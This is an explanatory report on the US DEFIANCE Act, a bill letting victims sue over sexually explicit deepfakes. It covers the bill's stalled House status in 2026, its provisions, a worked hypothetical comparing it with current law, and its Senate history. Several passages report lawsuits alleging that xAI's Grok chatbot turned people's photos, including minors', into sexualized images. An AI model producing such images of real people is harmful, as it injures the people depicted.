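# The House of Representatives' delay on the DEFIANCE Act after the Senate passed it in January 2026

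## The DEFIANCE Act and its status in December 2026

The DEFIANCE Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI or other software so that it falsely appears to show a real person. The Senate passed the bill as S. 1837 on January 13, 2026, and the House of Representatives received it the same day. As of early December 2026, the House has not voted on it, so it is not law.

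The bill is officially "held at the desk", which means the House has received it but has neither sent it to a committee nor scheduled a vote. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, which collects politicians' public statements on the bill, gave that status as of December 2, 2026. The last entry in FastDemocracy's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a log of official actions on the bill, is from January 13. On November 17, CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* described the bill as stalled. A day later, Landers (2026) reported in *Paris Hilton pushes for law against deepfakes* that Hilton was still urging lawmakers to pass it.

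The House's own version, H.R. 3562, has got no further. Its sponsors introduced it on May 21, 2025, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee the same day. LegisLetter's *H.R. 3562*, a bill tracker's page last updated on April 23, 2026, lists no hearing or committee vote since then. In July 2026, Fox News' *Bipartisan push to sue AI companies over deepfake images* still gave the 2025 referral as the bill's status. The months since are less well documented, but a hearing on such a widely publicized bill would probably have made the news.

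### What the bill would do

DEFIANCE stands for Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits. The act would let a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who, without that person's consent, knowingly made it, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it, according to the House sponsors' summary in the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026). The bill's legal term for such material is "intimate digital forgery", which also appears in the official title of the House version, as reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 3562* (2025). The term is much narrower than "deepfake" and would not cover, for example, a fake video of a politician giving a speech.

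The bill would create a civil right of action, which is a legal right to sue a wrongdoer for money or a court order. The main difference from a criminal law is that the victim, rather than a prosecutor, decides whether to bring a case. The victim usually has to find a lawyer and must identify somebody to sue. A conviction in a criminal case can also mean prison. Congress had already dealt with a different side of the problem in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Hoodline's *DC Power Players Turn Up Heat on DEFIANCE Act* (2026) describes as a platform-removal law. That act became law on May 19, 2025, two days before the DEFIANCE Act's sponsors introduced the present bill.

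### Two chambers, two bills and one deadline

For a bill to become law, the House and Senate normally have to pass exactly the same text, and the president has to sign it. Sponsors often introduce matching bills, called companions, in both chambers so that neither has to wait for the other to start. S. 1837 and H.R. 3562 are companions, and the bill tracker LegiPlex's page *US Federal House Bill HB3562* marks the Senate bill as "Same As" the House one. The Senate passed S. 1837 without amendment, so the text at the House desk has not changed since May 2025.

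Having a companion doesn't get around the same-text requirement, and this affects what the House would actually have to do:

- If the House passed S. 1837 exactly as it stands, the bill would go to the president with no further vote in the Senate.
- If the House changed even a few words of S. 1837, the Senate would have to agree to the change.
- If the House passed H.R. 3562 instead, the Senate would have to pass that bill as well, although it has already approved the same provisions under another number.

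The Senate bill is therefore the one closest to becoming law, even though no House committee has backed it. When a Senate bill arrives, the Speaker can refer it to a committee or hold it at the Speaker's desk, where it stays available for a vote if the leadership wants one. This is not unusual. LegiScan's *US SB2296* gives the same status, dated November 12, 2025, for a Senate version of the annual defense policy bill. Leaders may hold a bill at the desk because they expect to bring it up soon, haven't decided what to do with it, or don't intend to bring it up. The status alone doesn't show which of these applies to the DEFIANCE Act.

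The House has until the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, to pass the DEFIANCE Act. A bill dies if it has not passed both chambers by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. Bills do carry over from the first year to the second, so the Senate could pass the act in January 2026 even though it dated from the previous May. An earlier version, S. 3696, passed the Senate in July 2024 and died when the 118th Congress ended without a House vote. In late November 2026, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future warned supporters in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the bill would die again unless the House voted before its December break.

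### What "unanimous consent" shows

Both times, the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent. Under this procedure, a senator asks the chamber to pass a bill, and it passes without a roll-call vote if no senator present objects. In June 2024, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, blocked the earlier version by objecting, saying it was too broad. The Senate passed it the following month.

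No senator objected when the Senate passed the bill in January 2026. This is meaningful because party leaders usually notify every senator's office before a unanimous consent request, so a senator with a serious complaint would normally have had a chance to raise it. But no senator cast a recorded vote, so the passage does not show that 100 senators voted yes. The Lobby's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a page that tracks roll calls, lists none for S. 1837.

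Press coverage often blurs how the Senate passed the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Paris Hilton teams up with AOC* reported that it passed "unanimously", which is common shorthand but easy to misread as a vote of 100 to 0. LegisLetter's *S. 1837* lists the bill as "Passed 143-147", which looks like a vote count but refers to pages S143 to S147 of the Congressional Record, the official report of floor proceedings.

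The public positions of individual members are hard to find. As of December 2, Semblen had statements of support from eight of the 533 serving members of the two chambers (three Democrats and five Republicans), no statements of opposition, and 525 members "not on record". The true number of supporters is certainly higher than eight. H.R. 3562 has 53 cosponsors (members who formally add their names to a bill) by LegisLetter's count, but Semblen classifies members only by their own quoted words or by news reports of them. Still, the 525 illustrate that a bill can pass the Senate by unanimous consent without most senators having to explain what they think of it.

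### The people involved

Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the bill in the Senate. His main Republican partner was Lindsey Graham of South Carolina. Graham made the bill a priority in his last months, according to the Riverfront Times, and died suddenly in the summer of 2026. U.S. Congress' *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images And Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2025* (2025), the official record of the bill's introduction, lists seven other senators who joined them at the start, including the Republicans Mike Lee and Josh Hawley and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

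Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, is the House sponsor, and her Republican partner is Laurel Lee of Florida. Six Democrats and six Republicans introduced the bill, H.R. 3562. The cosponsors who attended a press conference in January 2026 covered nearly the full political range of the House. ArcaMax listed both Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, and Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, among them.

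Ocasio-Cortez's prominence as one of the best-known Democrats in the country has become part of the dispute. In July 2026, Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* relayed a report that House Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny her a success before a possible presidential run in 2028. She has made a similar accusation. The most visible campaigner for the bill outside Congress is Paris Hilton, the media personality and businesswoman. An ex-boyfriend leaked an explicit video of her when she was 19, and she says that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online.

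As Speaker, Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, presides over the House and leads its majority party. The Speaker refers bills to committees and, with other majority leaders, largely decides which bills the full House debates and votes on, and when. Members have ways to force a vote against the Speaker's wishes, but these are slow and seldom succeed.

Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, chairs the House Judiciary Committee. The chairman decides which bills before the committee get a hearing, where witnesses testify, and which get a markup, where members propose changes and vote on whether to send the bill to the full House. Most bills get neither and go no further.

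The House version of the bill, H.R. 3562, is in Jordan's Judiciary Committee, while the Senate version, S. 1837, is at the Speaker's desk and has never been referred to that committee. Johnson could therefore bring the Senate version to the floor without any action by Jordan, although a Speaker would ordinarily consult the chairman of the relevant committee.

People who complain about the delay don't always say which version of the bill they mean. Ocasio-Cortez asked Johnson for a vote in January, but by July she was telling reporters to "ask Jim Jordan". Fight for the Future names only Johnson. Johnson told reporters in July that he supported the bill but was unsure of its status in committee, according to The Daily Wire's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don't Want To Pass It*, which drew on reporting by Politico. That answer makes sense for H.R. 3562 but not for S. 1837, which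 is not in a committee and which Johnson himself can schedule.

### Timeline, January 2024 to December 2026

- January 30, 2024: Durbin introduces the first version, S. 3696, in the Senate.
- July 23, 2024: The Senate passes S. 3696 by unanimous consent; the House never votes on it.
- May 21, 2025: Durbin and Ocasio-Cortez introduce the present bills, S. 1837 and H.R. 3562.
- January 13, 2026: The Senate passes S. 1837 by unanimous consent, and the House holds it at the desk.
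- January 22, 2026: Ocasio-Cortez, Lee and Hilton call on Johnson to schedule a vote.
- July 2026: Reports appear that Republican leaders are holding the bill back; Johnson says he supports it.
- November 17, 2026: Hilton returns to the Capitol to ask again for a House vote.
- December 2, 2026: S. 1837 is still at the House desk, a month before the 119th Congress ends.

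## What a victim can do under current law and what the bill would add

Suppose Dana, an adult, finds three realistic fake nude images of herself on a social network. Kyle, a former classmate, made them by taking a photo of her in ordinary clothes from her Instagram account and putting it through a "nudify" app, which uses AI to replace clothing with a nude body. He then posted them next to her name. Dana didn't agree to any of this. She wants the images removed, and she wants compensation for her therapy bills and missed work.

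Dana and Kyle are invented, but real victims describe similar experiences. In January 2026, three Arizona women sued several men and companies in state court over pornographic videos that the women say were made by feeding their Instagram posts into AI tools, according to Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026).

Current law gives Dana a fairly good way to get the images removed and an uncertain way to get compensation. S. 1837 would mostly make it easier to get compensation from Kyle. It would do much less against the app or the social network.

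### Getting the images removed

Dana's quickest option comes from U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The act applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry users' posts, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email services and internet access providers are exempt. Dana has to send the network a written request with:

- her signature and contact details
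- enough information for the network to find the images
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that they are nonconsensual

The network then has 48 hours to remove the images and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. Dana doesn't need a lawyer or have to know who posted the images. But if copies turn up on other sites, she has to send each site a request too.

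Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up this process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has enforced the requirement since then. That month the FTC sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. It also warned 12 companies offering nudify tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave people no way to request removal. A company that doesn't comply risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, none of which would go to Dana. If the network ignored her request, she could complain to the FTC, but the act gives her no right to sue.

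It is unclear whether the removal duty covers deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service explained the problem in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The criminal part of the act deals separately with "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal part mentions only the first, so a court could conclude that Congress left deepfakes out of the removal duty. But the act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which would mean the duty does cover them.

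The second reading seems stronger because it follows from the act's own definition. The FTC also reads the act this way. In consumer advice republished in the Hays Post's *FTC: Was your intimate image shared online without your consent?* (2026), the agency tells victims that platforms must remove deepfakes as well.

### Getting Kyle prosecuted

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a digital forgery of an adult online without that person's consent. Prosecutors must show that the publisher intended to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm, or that the publication caused it. The crime doesn't cover matters of public concern, or anything the person depicted voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. Kyle's posts seem to fit, and he could go to prison for up to two years. The maximum would be three years if Dana were a minor. Threatening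 to post a deepfake of an adult carries up to 18 months.

The federal act makes it a crime to publish the images but not to make them, so Kyle would not have broken it if he had only kept them on his phone. Sending them to a single friend might not count either, because the act doesn't define "publish" and, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, a court could take the word to mean making something generally known. Some states go further, including New Jersey, which makes it a crime to make such images as well as to distribute them, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5.

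Dana can report Kyle, but prosecutors would have to take up the case and prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. If a court convicts him, it must order him to pay restitution for her losses, which is the only money she can get under the act. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026), but three images of a private person could easily be a lower priority.

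### Suing under the 2022 federal law

If Kyle had posted a real nude photo, Dana would already have a good federal case. Since October 2022, a federal law, 15 U.S.C. 6851, has let people sue over the sharing of their intimate images. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022) described it as the first federal law aimed at such sharing.

Under the U.S. Code section *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* (2022), a victim can sue someone who discloses an intimate image of them knowing that they haven't consented, or recklessly disregarding whether they have. Recklessness roughly means ignoring an obvious risk. The victim can claim legal costs plus either their actual losses or $150,000 in "liquidated damages", a sum the law fixes so that victims don't have to prove how much they lost. A judge can also order the defendant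 to stop showing or sharing the image.

But Kyle's images are fake, and section 6851 doesn't mention fakes. In May 2025 the Congressional Research Service called it "not settled" whether the section covers them. The wording gives each side something to argue with:

- Dana's lawyer could point out that the section protects anyone whose body appears "in whole or in part" and who is identifiable, for example by her face. Dana's real face is in the images.
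- Kyle's lawyer could answer that an intimate image has to show the uncovered private parts "of an identifiable individual". The private parts in these images aren't Dana's, because software invented them.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has made the question harder. Congress addressed digital forgeries in that act but didn't add them to section 6851, so a court might infer that Congress meant the older right to sue to cover only real images. Or a court might apply the newer act's definition, which treats a forgery as a kind of intimate image, and let Dana's case go ahead.

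At least one student has received some help from a federal court. The Westfield Leader (2024) reported that a New Jersey student sued a classmate over doctored nude images and asked for $150,000 for each time anyone shared them, the sum in section 6851. The judge temporarily barred the classmate from viewing or sharing the images and from deleting data on his devices. Such an order protects a victim while her case continues, but it doesn't decide whether she will win, so it leaves the question about fakes open.

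Even with a real image, the victim has to prove who shared it. In a 2025 case under section 6851 before the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, the defendant agreed that the video was an intimate image of the plaintiff but denied disclosing it to anyone, so the court had to decide as a question of fact whether she had. Dana would likewise need proof that Kyle shared the image, such as account records or messages in which he admits it.

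### Suing under state law

Dana may do better in a state court, depending on where she lives. According to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, a tracker of state laws, many states have extended their intimate-image laws to cover AI-generated images, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves those laws in force. Illinois and California show how much these laws can differ.

In Illinois, Dana could sue Kyle without having to argue that the law covers fakes. Humanoid Liability, an unsigned legal website, describes an Illinois law in force since January 2024 that covers both making and distributing digitally altered sexual images. Labeling an image as fake is no defense. A victim can recover her losses or $10,000 from each defendant. S. 1837 would provide a similar remedy, but its fixed sum would be 15 times as large.

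California's law also targets the businesses behind deepfakes. A 2025 draft of Assembly Bill 621 (California Legislature, 2025) would have let victims sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps others create or share such material. In some circumstances, it would have presumed that a company providing services to a deepfake pornography site was knowingly or recklessly helping. The final wording may differ. According to Recording Law's *Teens Sue xAI Over Grok's Sexually Explicit Deepfake Images*, the law took effect on January 1, 2026, and district attorneys can use it to seek up to $250,000 per violation. In California, Dana might therefore have a claim against both Kyle and the companies that keep the nudify app running.

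### What S. 1837 would change

The DEFIANCE Act would rewrite section 6851 to cover fakes explicitly. This would end the argument about whose body is in Kyle's images. In the Senate-passed text, an image has to meet three conditions to count as an intimate digital forgery:

- It is an intimate image of an identifiable person, and it falsely represents either that person or whatever makes the image intimate.
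- Somebody made it with software, AI or other technological means, which includes altering a real photo.
- A reasonable person looking at the whole image could not tell it from a real one.

"Intimate" means roughly what it does in present law: nudity or sexual conduct. Kyle's images qualify if they are realistic enough. Adding an "AI-generated" label wouldn't help him, because the bill covers labeled fakes too. A cartoon of Dana would fall outside the definition, however offensive it was.

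The bill also wouldn't cover a realistic fake image of a woman in a bikini if it showed no nudity or sexual conduct. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a case involving this kind of image. In January 2026, a South Carolina woman sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after its chatbot Grok turned a clothed photo of her into one of her in a revealing bikini.

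The bill also covers more kinds of conduct than the present law, which deals only with disclosure. Dana could sue anyone who knowingly did one of the following:

- shared the forgery
- made it or kept it, intending to share it
- asked for it and received it
- made it without intending to share it, if the maker knew or recklessly disregarded that she was harmed or was likely to be

In each case, the victim must not have consented, and the defendant must have known this or recklessly disregarded it. Kyle would find it hard to claim that he thought Dana had agreed. A friend who asked Kyle for copies and got them would also be liable, but someone who came across the images while scrolling would not.

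A case against a stranger who reposted them would be harder to win. He might say he thought the images were real photos and so didn't *knowingly* share a forgery. The text doesn't make clear whether a defendant has to know the image is fake, so courts would have to decide.

The last item on the list is the largest addition. Kyle faces no liability under the TAKE IT DOWN Act or the current section 6851 as long as he keeps the images to himself. Dana could sue him under S. 1837 just for making them, if she could also show knowledge or recklessness about harm.

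Only the person in the image has the right to sue, although a guardian, a family member or another person the court approves can exercise it for someone who is a minor, incapacitated or dead. Dana would have 10 years to sue from the day she discovered the images or reasonably could have. For a victim who was a minor on that day, the 10 years would start at age 18. *DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, a summary of the bill's earlier version from Senator Durbin's office, describes 10 years as more than double the default limit.

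The bill would leave it to the judge whether a plaintiff can use a pseudonym, although Aikey (2026), writing for the University of Cincinnati Law Review, says that it would allow all plaintiffs to do so. Judges can already allow pseudonyms. Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* that in July 2026 a federal judge in California let a group of women suing xAI keep their names out of the case. The bill also spells out that a judge could seal documents that identify Dana and keep the images in the court's custody, so that the lawsuit didn't create more copies.

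The bill would also let a judge order Kyle to delete the images, while current law mentions only orders to stop displaying or disclosing them. The order would not bind strangers who had already saved copies.

### How much Dana could claim

The bill would let Dana claim either a fixed $150,000 or her actual losses plus any profits Kyle made from the images. The fixed sum would rise to $250,000 if Kyle's conduct was connected with his own actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment of her, or directly caused someone else to commit or attempt one of these acts. She could also claim her reasonable legal costs.

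In the first version of the case, Kyle only posts the images. Dana has lost $15,000 in therapy bills and wages, and Kyle has earned nothing, so she would choose the fixed sum.

In the second variant, Kyle posts Dana's phone number with the images and urges strangers to contact her, and one of them starts stalking her. Kyle also makes $400,000 selling access to a collection of deepfakes that includes hers. Her fixed sum is now $250,000, but she might get more by claiming his profits. She would only have to prove the $400,000 in revenue. Kyle would then have to prove his expenses and how much of the profit came from something other than her images. If he proves $90,000 in expenses, the profit is $310,000, or $325,000 with her own losses added. If he also shows that $100,000 of the profit came from images of other women, the total falls to $225,000, and she would do better with the fixed sum.

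The table assumes that Dana's legal costs are $60,000 in every case. All the figures except the two fixed sums are invented.

| Situation | Fixed sum | Losses plus profits | Better choice with legal costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kyle only posts the images | $150,000 | $15,000 | $210,000 |
| Stalking and sales, all profit counts | $250,000 | $325,000 | $385,000 |
| Stalking and sales, $100,000 of profit came from other images | $250,000 | $225,000 | $310,000 |

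The court could also award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The bill doesn't cap them, but the Constitution bars grossly excessive awards.

Two points could change these totals considerably. First, the bill doesn't define harassment. Dana's lawyer would probably argue that posting nude images next to her name is itself harassment, which would make the higher sum available even in the first variant. Second, a victim might be able to claim the fixed sum more than once. The New Jersey student asked for $150,000 per sharing, but S. 1837 doesn't provide for multiplying the sum by the number of images or posts, so the table counts it once. Aikey describes the fixed sums as maximums ("up to"), but in the bill's text they are set amounts.

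### Defendants whom Dana can't find or collect from

All of this assumes that Dana can identify Kyle, bring him before an American court and collect money from him, which many victims can't do.

If Kyle had posted anonymously, Dana could sue an unnamed person and ask the court for subpoenas, orders requiring the network and internet providers to hand over their information about the account. Aikey warns that this may not identify a poster who used public Wi-Fi or an overseas connection, and that the search can be expensive. Aikey suggests requiring AI tools to embed hidden data that a court could use to trace an image to a user's account. S. 1837 has no such requirement.

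Foreign defendants are hard to sue even when a victim knows their names. A 17-year-old from New Jersey says in a lawsuit that a classmate used ClothOff, one of the best-known nudify apps, to undress her in an Instagram photo, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. A clinic at Yale Law School sued in October 2025 to shut the app down. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and finding the defendants has been a challenge, according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*. A new right to sue in American courts would not make such defendants easier to find, and a judgment against them would be hard to enforce abroad.

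Kyle may also have no savings and a low-paid job. Dana could then win $150,000 and receive a few hundred dollars a month, or nothing, and that prospect could stop her from suing. The bill makes Kyle responsible for her legal costs, but a lawyer who expects to be paid that way will first ask whether he can pay. So the bill would probably be most useful against defendants with money or property, and least against teenagers and anonymous trolls.

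### Whether Dana could sue the app or the social network

The app and the network are likelier than Kyle to have money, so it matters a lot whether Dana could sue them. Journalists and lawyers have given different answers:

- Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reported that victims could sue the perpetrators who created the images.
- A published summary of Engadget's *Senate passes Defiance Act for a second time to address Grok deepfakes* refers to suits against "creators and hosts".
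- American Inns of Court's *Unmoderated and Unhinged*, a column for a lawyers' association, states that the bill would make platforms liable for hosting such material.

The bill doesn't exempt companies. Dana could sue "any person" who did one of the listed things, and in federal statutes "person" normally includes a company. Current law defines "disclose" to include making something accessible, and the bill keeps that definition. If the network left Kyle's images up after Dana complained, she could argue that it was knowingly disclosing them. This is the best argument that hosts would be liable.

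Section 230 of the Communications Act protects online services from many lawsuits over material that somebody else posted. It has an exception for federal criminal law but none for ordinary civil suits like Dana's. S. 1837 doesn't mention Section 230, and under one of its clauses the bill doesn't "impair, supersede, or limit" other federal law. The protection would therefore stay in place, and a network that only hosted Kyle's images would very likely get the case dismissed. The column is wrong on this point, and so is the Engadget summary if "hosts" means ordinary platforms. Bloomberg Government's account is more accurate, although it leaves out people who share the images or ask for them.

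The app is in a different position because it generated the images. Section 230 doesn't protect a company from claims over content it helped create or develop. Whether this includes an AI tool's output is an open question, which courts may help resolve in existing lawsuits. Three Tennessee teenagers are suing xAI, alleging that Grok turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. Their case could test how far the protection goes, according to Miller (2026) in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action by four people over sexualized Grok images. xAI wants the court to pause that case and move it to Texas.

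Even without Section 230, Dana would have to show that the company *knowingly* produced the forgery and knew, or recklessly disregarded, that she hadn't consented. But no employee looked at her photo before the software processed it. If the software was a nudify app, she could argue that the company built it to undress people and must have known that most of them hadn't consented. That argument seems reasonable, though no court has tested it under this bill. The argument would be much weaker against a company whose general-purpose chatbot is designed to refuse such requests but occasionally fails.

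So the bill would let Dana sue Kyle, might let her sue the app, and probably wouldn't let her sue the network. Against the network, she would still have to rely on the 48-hour removal rule.

### Free speech

Sexual images can count as speech under the First Amendment, even when they are fake and cruel. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts often apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech as little as possible. S. 1837 could face this test. That risk was presumably part of Senator Lummis's concern when she called the 2024 version too broad.

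Supporters of the bill can cite rulings from the highest courts of six states (Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas and Vermont). By May 2025, these courts had upheld state laws against sharing intimate images, mostly under strict scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those laws had strict requirements about what the defendant knew or intended, applied only to images of identifiable people and made exceptions for matters of public concern. S. 1837 also protects only identifiable people and keeps the exceptions in the current section 6851, including those for matters of public concern and for good-faith disclosures to the police or in legal proceedings.

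But the bill goes beyond those state laws in ways that a court might find important:

- Recklessness about consent is enough, whereas the Congressional Research Service describes the state laws as requiring knowledge or a specific intent.
- It covers making an image that nobody else ever sees.
- It covers fakes with clear labels, so the government couldn't defend it simply as a law against deceiving people.
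- A defendant could owe $150,000 even if the victim proved no financial loss.

Of these, covering images that someone makes but never shares looks the hardest to defend. Laws on intimate images are usually justified by the harm that sharing them does to the victim, which is harder to argue when the images haven't left the maker's computer. The bill tries to address this by requiring, in such cases, that the maker knew about the harm or was reckless about it. The objection to covering labeled fakes seems weaker, because Dana's colleagues would still see what looks like her naked body even if the caption identified it as fake.

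One exception may be too generous to defendants. The bill bars suits over "commercial pornographic content", meaning material whose producers must keep records of performers under federal law, unless someone made it by force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion of the person shown. A common type of deepfake puts a victim's face on a performer in a professional video, and its maker might argue that the result is still commercial pornography. Courts would have good reason to reject that argument, since it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but clearer wording would have avoided the question.

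The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group that works on online speech, endorsed the earlier version of the bill in 2024. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, endorsed the current one in January 2026. These endorsements carry some weight because both groups often object to internet laws they consider too broad, but their support doesn't show how a court would rule.

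The bill's design may help explain this support. Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act argue that platforms will remove lawful posts because they have only 48 hours to act and are not liable for removing too much in good faith. S. 1837 imposes no such duty on platforms. Kyle would have to delete the images only if a judge ordered it. He could contest the order, although a judge could issue a temporary one before trial.

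The bill is also narrower than a ban on the technology. Minnesota has passed a law against "nudification" tools, and xAI sued to block it in July 2026. Masnick (2026), a critic of both Musk and the tools, argued on the technology site Techdirt that the Minnesota law was "ridiculously overbroad" and pretty clearly unconstitutional. This criticism doesn't apply as easily to S. 1837, which requires a victim to show what a particular defendant did with a particular image and what that defendant knew.

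If a court struck down part of the bill, such as the rule on images that nobody shares, a severability clause would keep the rest in force. Dana's claim against Kyle for posting the images would survive.

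## How the bill passed the Senate in 2024 and again in 2026

In late January 2024, sexually explicit deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, formerly Twitter. One post drew more than 47 million views before X took it down, and X blocked searches for Swift's name for two days. On January 30, Durbin introduced S. 3696, the first DEFIANCE Act, with Graham, Hawley and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

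The Swift images probably affected when Durbin introduced the bill more than what was in it, though press coverage presented the bill as a response to them. The text in the Congressional Record (2024) for that day makes detailed changes to section 6851, the 2022 law on intimate images, and few Senate offices could write such a bill in a week.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House companion, H.R. 7569, in March. Her office's press release, *Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Introduction of DEFIANCE Act* (2024), gives the date as March 7, but the official log of actions at GovInfo, the government's publishing site, shows the bill going to the House Judiciary Committee on March 6. It had eight cosponsors:

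- Republicans: Mike Garcia of California, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, Lori Chavez-DeRemer of Oregon and Max Miller of Ohio
- Democrats: Jennifer Wexton of Virginia, Ted Lieu of California, Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Deborah Ross of North Carolina

Ocasio-Cortez had a personal reason to take up the issue. She was scrolling through X during a staff meeting when she saw an AI-generated image of someone forcing her into a sexual act, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Victory! Senate Passes DEFIANCE Act to Combat Sexual Deepfakes*.

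### Lummis's objection in June 2024

Durbin first tried to pass the bill on June 12, 2024, by unanimous consent. He then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, which had not voted on the bill, so he also asked the Senate to release it from the committee.

In his speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), he described a case at a high school in his home state of Illinois, where at least 22 students had learned that year that deepfakes of them were circulating online. Somebody had made one by digitally undressing two girls in a prom photo. To show that the bill respected free speech, he quoted the Center for Democracy and Technology's *DEFIANCE Act Endorsement Letter* (2024), sent to him nine days earlier.

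Lummis then objected, which was enough to stop the bill. She said she strongly supported its intent but that its definitions and its "wide net of liability" were too broad. Her argument was that:

- the bill would make platforms liable for deepfakes that they might be hosting without knowing it
- platforms would therefore have to police their users' posts constantly
- even those making good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes could face a flood of frivolous lawsuits
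- the cost would hold back American technology companies

Durbin answered that there was "no liability under this proposed law for tech platforms". He added that the bill applied only to people who knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the person shown had not consented.

Both senators overstated their case. A platform that didn't know it was hosting a deepfake would not be liable, because the bill covers only knowing disclosure. But the bill has never exempted platforms either. Their main protection comes from Section 230, which the bill does not change. Lummis's best point was that a company has to pay lawyers even to get a hopeless case dismissed.

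Lummis named an alternative, a bill by Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, which later became the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Six days after her objection, she announced that she was cosponsoring it, as Huggins reported in *Senator who blocked Democrat bill to penalize non-consensual deepfakes*. The bill's 48-hour removal rule makes it a strange choice for somebody worried about burdens on platforms, but it gives victims no right to sue. Her position therefore makes most sense as opposition to private lawsuits, which the DEFIANCE Act is meant to allow.

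Huggins also noted an earlier Daily Dot report that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and one of Lummis's financial backers, had invested in an AI platform that profited from nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. That connection doesn't show why Lummis objected.

### What changed before the July vote

The Senate passed the bill six weeks later. There is only weak evidence that Durbin had rewritten it to satisfy Lummis.

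On June 12, Durbin asked the Senate to pass a substitute, a new text that would replace the whole bill. The Congressional Record for that day doesn't include the substitute, so the closest comparison is between the bill Durbin introduced in January and the version that passed in July, which appears in the Record as amendment 3049.

| | January 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a forgery without intending to share it | The maker must have known, or recklessly disregarded, that the person didn't consent | The maker must also have known, or recklessly disregarded, that the person was harmed or was likely to be |
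| Fixed sum | $150,000 | $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment |
| Defendant's profits | Not mentioned | The victim can claim them |
| Punitive damages | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Court orders | Stop showing or sharing the image | Also delete or destroy it |
| Fakes that are obviously fake from context | Only labels and similar information mentioned | Covered, like labeled fakes |

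The July text also has nine findings about the harm that deepfakes do, which the January text lacked.

Only the first change in the table clearly narrows the bill. Most of the others make it more expensive to lose a case, the opposite of what Lummis wanted. Neither version has a clause about platforms, so her main complaint applied equally to both.

The changes may also have come before her objection. In both June and July, the senator asking for passage called the new text the "Durbin-Grassley substitute", which suggests that the two versions were the same or very similar. The wording was final by July 11 at the latest, when Durbin filed it as an amendment to the annual defense policy bill, according to the Congressional Record, but nothing came of that amendment. Its listed sponsors include Graham but not Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican, so it is unclear why the substitute carried Grassley's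 name.

Lummis did not speak when the bill came up again, and it is unclear why she stopped objecting. She may have received private assurances, been satisfied with her support for Cruz's bill, or decided that blocking a bill for deepfake victims a second time wasn't worth the criticism.

### Passage in July 2024 and the House's response

The Senate passed S. 3696 on July 23, 2024, at the request of Schumer, then the majority leader. The proceedings fill less than a page of the Congressional Record (*Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2024*, 2024). Some secondary sources give the wrong date, including the timeline in the Sexual Violence Prevention Association's *Tell Congress to pass The DEFIANCE Act*, which lists July 24, possibly because the House received the bill that day.

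The Senate used unanimous consent to release the bill from committee, take it up and adopt the new text, but GovInfo lists final passage as a voice vote, in which senators call out yes or no and individual votes are not recorded. The usual description of the vote as "unanimous consent" is therefore also slightly inaccurate, though the difference hardly matters here because no senator spoke against the bill or asked for a recorded vote.

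The House received the bill at 3:55 p.m. the next day and held it at the desk seven minutes later, the last action in the log. The House version, H.R. 7569, did not advance after it was referred to the Judiciary Committee in March. Both bills died when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

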